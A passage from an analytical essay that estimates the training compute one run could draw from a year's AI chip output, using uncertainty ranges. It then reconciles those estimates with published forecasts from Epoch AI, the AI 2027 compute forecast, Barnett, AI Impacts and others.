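If a run has to stay at one site, the size of the largest site limits S to about 3.6% for 2025's output. The middle estimate for an OpenAI run, 260,000 H100e, is close to the 250,000 that the company's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had at the end of 2025. The high estimate, about 920,000 H100e, is twice the size of the largest site at that time, so it would require training across several sites. The limit doesn't apply to a run across several sites, but communication between them lowers utilization somewhat, so U should be lower.

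Mixed hardware can lower either S or U. If a run uses only one maker's chips, it can't use the rest of the year's output, which lowers the maximum S. Nvidia's chips make up about 63% of the computing power in the 2025 sales estimates, so even a government that requisitioned the entire year's output might get only that much of it into one run. If a run combines different makers' chips, S can be higher, but U must include the time that faster chips spend waiting for slower ones.

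The critical batch size should lower S instead of U, because chips working on an oversized batch still have a high MFU. A budget should leave out chips that could only be used by making the batch larger than is useful. The latency wall also limits S, to at most the wall's FLOP limit divided by the FLOP that the whole year's chip output could supply in the same time. For 2025 that ratio is far above 1, so the wall has no effect.

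Limited bandwidth lowers U gradually. A three-month run on all of 2025's chip output would be about twice Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's threshold for an ordinary model on H100s. Under their scaling rules, U would fall to roughly two-thirds of its normal value, from 20% to about 13% in FP8. An MoE model would stay below its threshold, so its U would need no correction.

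## Complete estimates and how far they disagree

By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia sold about 2.67 million H100s and H200s in 2024. If all of them had run at their dense BF16 peak for 100 days, they would have done

2.67e6 chips × 989e12 FLOP/s × 8.64e6 s ≈ 2.3e28 FLOP

At 40% utilization, or about 400 teraFLOP/s per chip, the total falls to about 9e27.

Grok 4's training run, the largest on Epoch AI's list, took an estimated 5e26 FLOP, or 5 to 6% of what the 2024 chips could have done in 100 days. The list may be missing larger runs since then, because Epoch AI has little information about closed models after early 2025.

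Dividing the Grok 4 compute estimate by the estimated 246 million H100-hours gives 565 teraFLOP/s per chip. In BF16 that would be 57% of the peak, more than H100s achieved in a well-tuned benchmark of Llama 3 405B. In FP8 it would be 29%, which is high but plausible. Either xAI did much of the training in FP8, or one of the two estimates is inaccurate.

### Adding the uncertainty

The 9e27 FLOP estimate assumes that one run uses every chip for exactly 100 days. A fuller estimate gives each factor except P a 90% range. Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether training could keep scaling until 2030 assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that one company could gather 10 to 40% of the available chips. Large BF16 runs on H100s suggest a utilization of 0.30 to 0.45.

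The low ends of Epoch AI's four quarterly intervals add up to 2.28 million chips, and the high ends to 3.14 million. These totals are 15% below and 17% above the central estimate, so both are within a factor of 1.18 of it. Adding the ends this way assumes that the errors in all four quarters go in the same direction.

The calculation treats each factor as log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A value more than twice the middle one is then as likely as a value less than half of it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and when independent quantities add, their variances add too. So if each factor has a half-width

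h = ½ × ln(high end ÷ low end)

then the half-width of the product is the square root of the sum of the squares.

| Factor | 90% range | Middle | h | h² | Part of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2.67M, divided or multiplied by 1.18 | 2.67M | 0.166 | 0.027 | 2% |
| U | 0.30–0.45 | 0.37 | 0.203 | 0.041 | 4% |
| T | 60–270 days | 127 days | 0.752 | 0.566 | 51% |
| S | 10–40% | 20% | 0.693 | 0.480 | 43% |
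| C | 7e26–6e27 FLOP | 2.1e27 FLOP | 1.056 | 1.115 | 100% |

A half-width of 1.056 corresponds to a factor of e^1.056, or about 2.9, on either side of the middle estimate. Multiplying all the low ends together, and likewise all the high ends, would give a range of 3.5e26 to 1.3e28 FLOP. That range is more than four times as wide, because reaching either end requires all four factors to be wrong in the same direction.

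Run length and share account for 94% of the sum. Knowing the exact number of chips would only reduce the factor from 2.87 to 2.84. Knowing the run length would reduce it to 2.1, and knowing the share as well would reduce it to 1.3.

The result of simulating this also depends on whether one takes the median or the average. A log-normal distribution has a long upper tail, so the average here is about 2.6e27 FLOP, 23% above the median.

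### When the factors move together

The factors probably aren't independent. A developer with few chips may train for longer to compensate, so T and S would move in opposite directions, but a developer that wants a record-breaking model may choose both more chips and a longer run. A correlation r between the logarithms of T and S adds 2 × r × 0.752 × 0.693 to the sum of squares and leaves the middle estimate unchanged.

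| Correlation between T and S | 90% range for C | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.0e27–4.6e27 FLOP | 4.7 |
| 0 | 7.4e26–6.1e27 FLOP | 8.3 |
| +0.5 | 5.9e26–7.7e27 FLOP | 12.9 |

Correlations with utilization (U) matter much less because U has a narrow range. If larger runs had lower utilization, with a correlation of −0.5 between S and U, the factor of 2.9 would fall only to 2.7.

FP8 doubles peak throughput P but lowers utilization U to 0.6 to 0.8 times its BF16 value. A simulation that drew number format and utilization independently would often pair the FP8 peak with a utilization typical of BF16, making those results 25 to 67% too high.

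### A more realistic share

Grok 4's training compute of 5e26 FLOP is below the range of 7e26 to 6e27 FLOP. The range assumes a developer puts at least a tenth of a year's H100s into one run, and the known runs used fewer. Grok 3, for example, used an estimated 100,000 H100s, under 4% of the number Nvidia sold in 2024.

Evidence on how developers divide their chips suggests a share of 1 to 5% of the whole year's output, including chips from other makers. All AI chips sold in 2024 total about 5 million H100e. Applying that share, and widening BF16 utilization to 15–45% to cover mixture-of-experts models, gives a middle estimate of 3.2e26 FLOP and a 90% range of 9e25 to 1.1e27.

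This range includes Grok 4 and the largest runs of 2024, which may have used around 3e26 FLOP. The agreement is encouraging but isn't an independent test, because estimates of some of the same runs helped set the range for S.

### The same calculation for 2025 and 2026

The 2025 estimate starts from 13 million H100e, with a range of 11 to 16 million. The 2026 estimate starts from the projection of a little over 30 million, and the table allows for an error of 25% either way. The last column assumes a share of 1 to 5%, a run of 60 to 270 days, and utilization of 15–45% of the BF16 peak for 2024 and 10–35% of the FP8 peak for the later years.

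| Year's chips | Output in H100e | All chips, 100 days at BF16 peak | The same at 40% utilization | One run, with 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 million | 4.3e28 FLOP | 1.7e28 FLOP | 3.2e26 (9e25–1.1e27) |
| 2025 | 13 million | 1.1e29 FLOP | 4.4e28 FLOP | 1.2e27 (3e26–4e27) |
| 2026 | 30 million | 2.6e29 FLOP | 1.0e29 FLOP | 2.7e27 (8e26–1e28) |

The middle estimate for one run grows almost ninefold between 2024's chips and 2026's. The larger output multiplies the estimate by six, and the switch from BF16 to FP8 multiplies it by another 1.4. A developer that could gather 20% of the output would have about nine times the compute shown in the last column for each year.

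If installation takes three months, a training run using all of 2026's chips could start in April 2027. The estimate of 2.7e27 FLOP therefore applies to models that would come out in late 2027 or later.

### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study projected that by 2030 chip production would let one developer use 100 million H100e in a training run of 9e29 FLOP. Each H100e would then contribute 9e21 FLOP. Dividing by the peak speed gives the product of run length and utilization that the projection implies:

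| Format | Dense peak per H100 | Run length × utilization | Run length at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 1,979 teraFLOP/s | 53 days | 132 days |
| BF16 | 989 teraFLOP/s | 105 days | 263 days |

The FP8 reading fits Epoch AI's other assumptions much better. It implies a run of 132 days, close to the middle of the two-to-nine-month range, while the other reading implies 263 days, almost at the upper end. Epoch AI's worked examples also use the FP8 rate and 40% utilization. Recent FP8 runs have had utilization closer to 20%, which would halve the 9e29 FLOP estimate.

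The study uses the number 100 million for two different quantities. The first is world production. Epoch AI calculated that a smaller run of 2e29 FLOP would need 16 to 20 million H100e, so the world would have to make about 100 million if one laboratory could get at most a fifth of production. The second, in the median projection, is the number of chips that one run could use after other companies and other work have taken theirs.

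The projection also counts the accumulated stock of chips, so it is larger than an estimate from one year's output. Epoch AI's central estimate of the largest run's share was 26%. If 100 million H100e are 26% of the stock, the whole stock would be about 385 million H100e.

Epoch AI got the 26% by multiplying two numbers. It looked at the companies with the most chips at the start of 2024 and estimated that Google had 33% of the world's total. It then assumed that training would use 80% of a company's chips. The 80% comes from assuming that training compute grows fourfold each year and that running last year's models takes as much compute as training them did. Training new models then takes four-fifths of the total.

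Later evidence supports much lower values for each part, at least for OpenAI in late 2025:

| Fraction | Epoch AI's 2024 assumption | OpenAI, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chips ÷ world stock | 33% | 11% |
| Research and training ÷ company's chips | 80% | 50% |
| One run ÷ research and training | 100% | 30% |
| Product | 26% | 1.7% |

The two products differ by a factor of 16. With OpenAI's fractions, a stock of 385 million H100e would give one run about 6 million of them and roughly 6e28 FLOP, if each chip still contributed 9e21 FLOP. Epoch AI used a larger share because it was asking what a company could do if it gave priority to one enormous run. To devote that share to one run, a company would have to stop most of its experiments for several months.

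The estimate of Google's share looks too high in hindsight. In 2024 Epoch AI thought Google had TPUs equivalent to 400,000 to 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI's later sales data include only about 207,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of TPUs up to the end of 2023, or 13% of the 1.57 million H100e that Nvidia and Google together added from 2022 onward. Those data leave out TPUs from before late 2022, so Google's true share was probably somewhat higher than 13%.

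Epoch AI's projection of chip supply has been more accurate. It expected the number of chip dies to grow by 30 to 100% per year and the speed of each chip by 44%. Together, these rates imply that total computing power grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold per year. Epoch AI later measured growth of about 2.5-fold per year for the years since 2024, which the projection covers. Its sales data show faster growth since 2022, 3.3-fold per year, but that figure includes the surge of 2023. TSMC's plan to expand packaging by 60% per year also looks accurate, since analysts' forecasts for the end of 2026 imply growth of about 63% per year from the end of 2024.

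If sales in 2026 reach 30 million H100e, cumulative sales will be about 50 million at the end of the year. That stock would need to grow by two-thirds annually to reach 385 million by the end of 2030. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold per year, the stock would pass 385 million early in 2029. But such growth may not last. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

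### The range around 2030

For the 2030 training run, Epoch AI gives 80% ranges of 20 to 400 million H100e for chips and 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP for compute. The chip range spans a factor of 20 and the compute range a factor of 50. If run length varied independently of chip supply, the compute range would span a factor of only about 29.

The extra width probably comes from the correlation of +0.5 that Epoch AI's study lists between run length and growth in chip production. The study's reason is that developers would train for longer if a chip shortage held them back, but that implies a negative correlation, with longer runs when production grows slowly. A correlation of +0.5 gives a compute range spanning a factor of about 53, close to the published 50, while −0.5 would give about 13.

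The check is approximate because the model contains other correlations. For example, faster chip improvement is correlated with shorter training runs, which narrows the range. Still, Epoch AI's published uncertainty range may be considerably wider than its reasoning supports.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman systems by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the chips the scenario would require. It projects that the world's stock will grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold per year.

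Dean divides that growth into two parts. He expects chips to do 1.35 times as much work per unit of silicon area each year, and factories to produce 1.65 times as much chip area. For the second figure, he assumes that packaging and memory capacity will double each year but that newer chips will be harder to make, which reduces the gain by a factor of 1.2. Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives 2.23.

He defines an H100e by Total Processing Performance, which multiplies speed by the number of bits, but calculates training compute at the 16-bit rate of 1e15 FLOP/s. The table below compares his figures with later estimates based on Epoch AI's data and Nvidia's specifications.

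| Quantity | Dean, April 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2023 | 2M H100e | 1.3M |
| Output in 2024 | 5M | 5M |
| Output in 2025 | 11M | 13M |
| Output in 2026 | 25M | about 30M if growth continued |
| Stock in March 2025 | 10M | about 9.3M sold since 2022 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18M | 20M |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 | 460,000 | 386,000 |
| Leading company's share in late 2025 | 9% | 9% of cumulative sales (OpenAI) |
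| Speed of Rubin compared with an H100 | 6 times in FP16 | 4 times in BF16, 8.8 times in FP8 |

His hardware forecast was good, though slightly too low for 2025. It came close to the actual stock at the end of 2025 partly because his errors cancelled out. He started with 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, while Epoch AI's data include only about 1.6 million sold since 2022, so the actual stock started lower and grew faster than he forecast. For the stock to grow from about 50 million at the end of 2026 to 100 million at the end of 2027, chipmakers would have to sell 50 million in 2027, about 1.7 times the projected sales for 2026.

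The Rubin forecast shows how the number format affects such a test. Dean expected 6e15 FLOP/s in FP16, but Nvidia specifies 4e15 in BF16, so his forecast was 50% too high. Comparing chips by their 8-bit speed would make it look too low.

For training runs, Dean multiplies the global stock by the leading company's share and by the part of its chips that it uses for training. The scenario's models have names from Agent-0 to Agent-4. For a given model, dividing the training compute by the number of chips, the length of the training period and 1e15 FLOP/s recovers the utilization:

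| Model | Training period | Chips used | Training compute | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 240,000 H100e | 1e27 FLOP | 20% |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 650,000 | 4e27 | 29% |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 1.9 million | 2e28 | 33% |
| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 2.3 million | 1e28 more | 27% |
| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 2.9 million | 1e28 more | 26% |

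Dean gives 40% utilization for his chart of company compute and 30% for his table of how the company uses it. The training runs match the 30% figure, within rounding. The scenario's companies train almost continuously, and Agent-2's training takes a full year, longer than Epoch AI's economic limit of 8.6 months.

These runs are harder to test than the chip supply. Agent-0's 1e27 FLOP by May 2025 is twice the estimate for Grok 4, which came out later. Agent-1's 4e27 is eight times that estimate and is at the top of the range for a run on 2025's chips. Agent-2's 2e28 would need about 15% of 2025's chip output for the year, even at Dean's utilization. Chip supply has kept up with the forecast, so if all of these runs turn out to be too large, the forecast will have overestimated the share of a company's fleet that goes to training.

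### Estimates of the world's hardware in 2023

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, by Matthew Barnett, estimated the world's stock of AI hardware in May 2023. Nvidia's data-center revenue was then about $15 billion per year. From that revenue and its past growth, Barnett inferred that the world had less than $75 billion worth of AI hardware comparable to the H100. At $30,000 each, $75 billion would buy 2.5 million H100s. He multiplied that number by about 4,000 teraFLOP/s per chip to get an upper bound of 1e22 FLOP/s.

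The 4,000 teraFLOP/s is the H100's sparse FP8 rate. The dense rates would give 5e21 FLOP/s in FP8 and 2.5e21 in BF16. Epoch AI's later data also suggest far fewer chips, with Nvidia and Google adding only about 520,000 H100e between the start of 2022 and mid-May 2023. Counting older chips would raise that number, but probably not to 2.5 million.

Barnett's figure was an upper bound, so a lower true value doesn't contradict it. He also wanted to know how many human-level AI workers the hardware could run, and he gave no training time or utilization. According to the later sales data, the world's stock of AI chips reached 1e22 FLOP/s in dense 8-bit arithmetic around October 2024.

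AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimated the world's total GPU and TPU capacity at 3.98e21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41e21 to 7.77e21. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, multiplied consulting firms' estimates of annual spending on GPUs by the average FLOP/s per dollar. It then subtracted chips that had probably stopped working, assuming an average life of six years.

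This total is similar to Barnett's, but it covers the whole GPU market, including gaming cards and probably the graphics processors inside Apple's devices. It also uses the FP32 rate for GPUs, which leaves out the fast 16-bit matrix units that do most of the computation in AI training. At FP32 rates, the AI chips Nvidia sold between the start of 2022 and March 2023 could supply at most about 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest must come from older chips and from GPUs that companies don't use to train large models.

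AI Impacts includes Google's TPUs at their BF16 rate because it treats BF16 and FP32 as similar. Its source says that the two formats have the same range, but range doesn't affect how fast a chip processes them. The effect on the total is small because TPUs contribute less than 1% of it.

As a check, AI Impacts calculated that Google's PaLM used about 0.01% of the world's capacity during its 64 days of training. But that compares PaLM's achieved rate with the peak rate of the world's chips. PaLM's 6,144 TPUs had a combined peak of 1.7e18 FLOP/s, which is 0.04% of the total. In December 2024, AI Impacts added a note acknowledging that its original analysis didn't distinguish typical from maximum performance.

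The starting value in *GATE* draws on two reference points, Barnett's 1e22 FLOP/s and an estimate of about 1e29 FLOP for the world. The second appears to come from Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023), which doesn't give that number but includes a quick estimate that GPT-4's training used about 0.01% of the world's computing resources. Dividing 2.1e25 FLOP by 0.01% gives 2e29 FLOP. Steinhardt doesn't say what period the world total covers. It would be about 2.6e22 FLOP/s if spread over a 95-day run, or about 7e21 FLOP/s over a full year.

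His estimate for a training run in 2030 is much smaller, at 1.0e28 FLOP. It is the geometric mean of two forecasts, 4.7e28 FLOP extrapolated from past models and 2.3e27 from the forecasting site Metaculus, and doesn't use chip supply. To reach it from Grok 4's 5e26 in 2025, training compute would have to grow only 1.8-fold per year. It has recently grown about fivefold per year, so his estimate will probably prove low unless growth slows sharply.

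The older *AI and Compute*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), did count annual output. It estimated that roughly 35 million accelerators reached data centers per year, about 3.6 times the 9.6 million chips that the main makers sold in 2025. CSET argued that the number didn't need to be precise, because its aim was to find when demand for compute would exceed supply. If demand grows fivefold per year, a 3.6-fold error moves that date by only nine or ten months. The same error would matter much more in an estimate of how much compute a given year's chips could supply.

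### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

The published figures range from 4e21 to 9e29, but some are rates and others are totals. They also count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Format | Duration | Utilization | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for 2030 | One run on accumulated stock | FP8 | 2–9 months | 40% | 26% | 9e29 FLOP |
| Dean, Agent-1 | One run on accumulated stock | FP16 | 8 months | about 30% | 3.6% | 4e27 FLOP |
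| Barnett, 2023 | Upper bound on AI chip stock | Sparse FP8 | None | 100% | 100% | 1e22 FLOP/s |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Stock of all GPUs and TPUs | FP32 and BF16 | None | 100% | 100% | 4e21 FLOP/s |
| *What will GPT 2030 look like* | One run, from trends | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 1e28 FLOP |

Barnett's bound shows how much definitions can matter. Multiplying 1e22 FLOP/s by 100 days gives almost 1e29 FLOP, which someone could mistake for the size of a training run that was possible in 2023. The table applies the missing corrections one at a time, assuming 30% utilization and a 2% share.

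| Correction | Compute for 100 days |
|---|---|
| None (sparse FP8 peak) | 8.6e28 FLOP |
| Dense instead of sparse | 4.3e28 |
| BF16 instead of FP8 | 2.2e28 |
| 30% utilization | 6.5e27 |
| 2% of the chips for one run | 1.3e26 |
| 520,000 H100e instead of 2.5 million | 2.7e25 |

The final figure is about 3,200 times smaller than the first and close to the estimate for GPT-4. Only the last correction, a factor of about five, concerns how much hardware existed. The others together reduce the figure by a factor of 670 and account for the difference between the world's peak capacity and the useful work of one run. The agreement with GPT-4 is partly luck, because OpenAI trained it in 2022, when there was less hardware.

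Estimates that describe a single run are less confusing to compare. Dean's Agent-1 uses 3.4 times as much compute as the middle estimate of 1.2e27 FLOP for a run on 2025's chips. The company he describes trains on 2.2 times as many H100e for 1.9 times as long. Each of its chips does 0.8 times as much work per second, because he assumes a 16-bit format. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from different assumptions about S and T.

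Epoch AI's 9e29 FLOP for 2030 is about 760 times the same middle estimate. A factor of 30 comes from comparing the whole stock in 2030 with one year's output in 2025. It mostly reflects five more years of chip production, on which the two estimates need not disagree. The other factors multiply to about 25, with 12 from Epoch AI's larger share and 2 from its higher utilization, while the run lengths are almost the same. Nearly half of the 12-fold difference in share would disappear if OpenAI devoted 80% of its chips to research and training and let one run use two-thirds of them.
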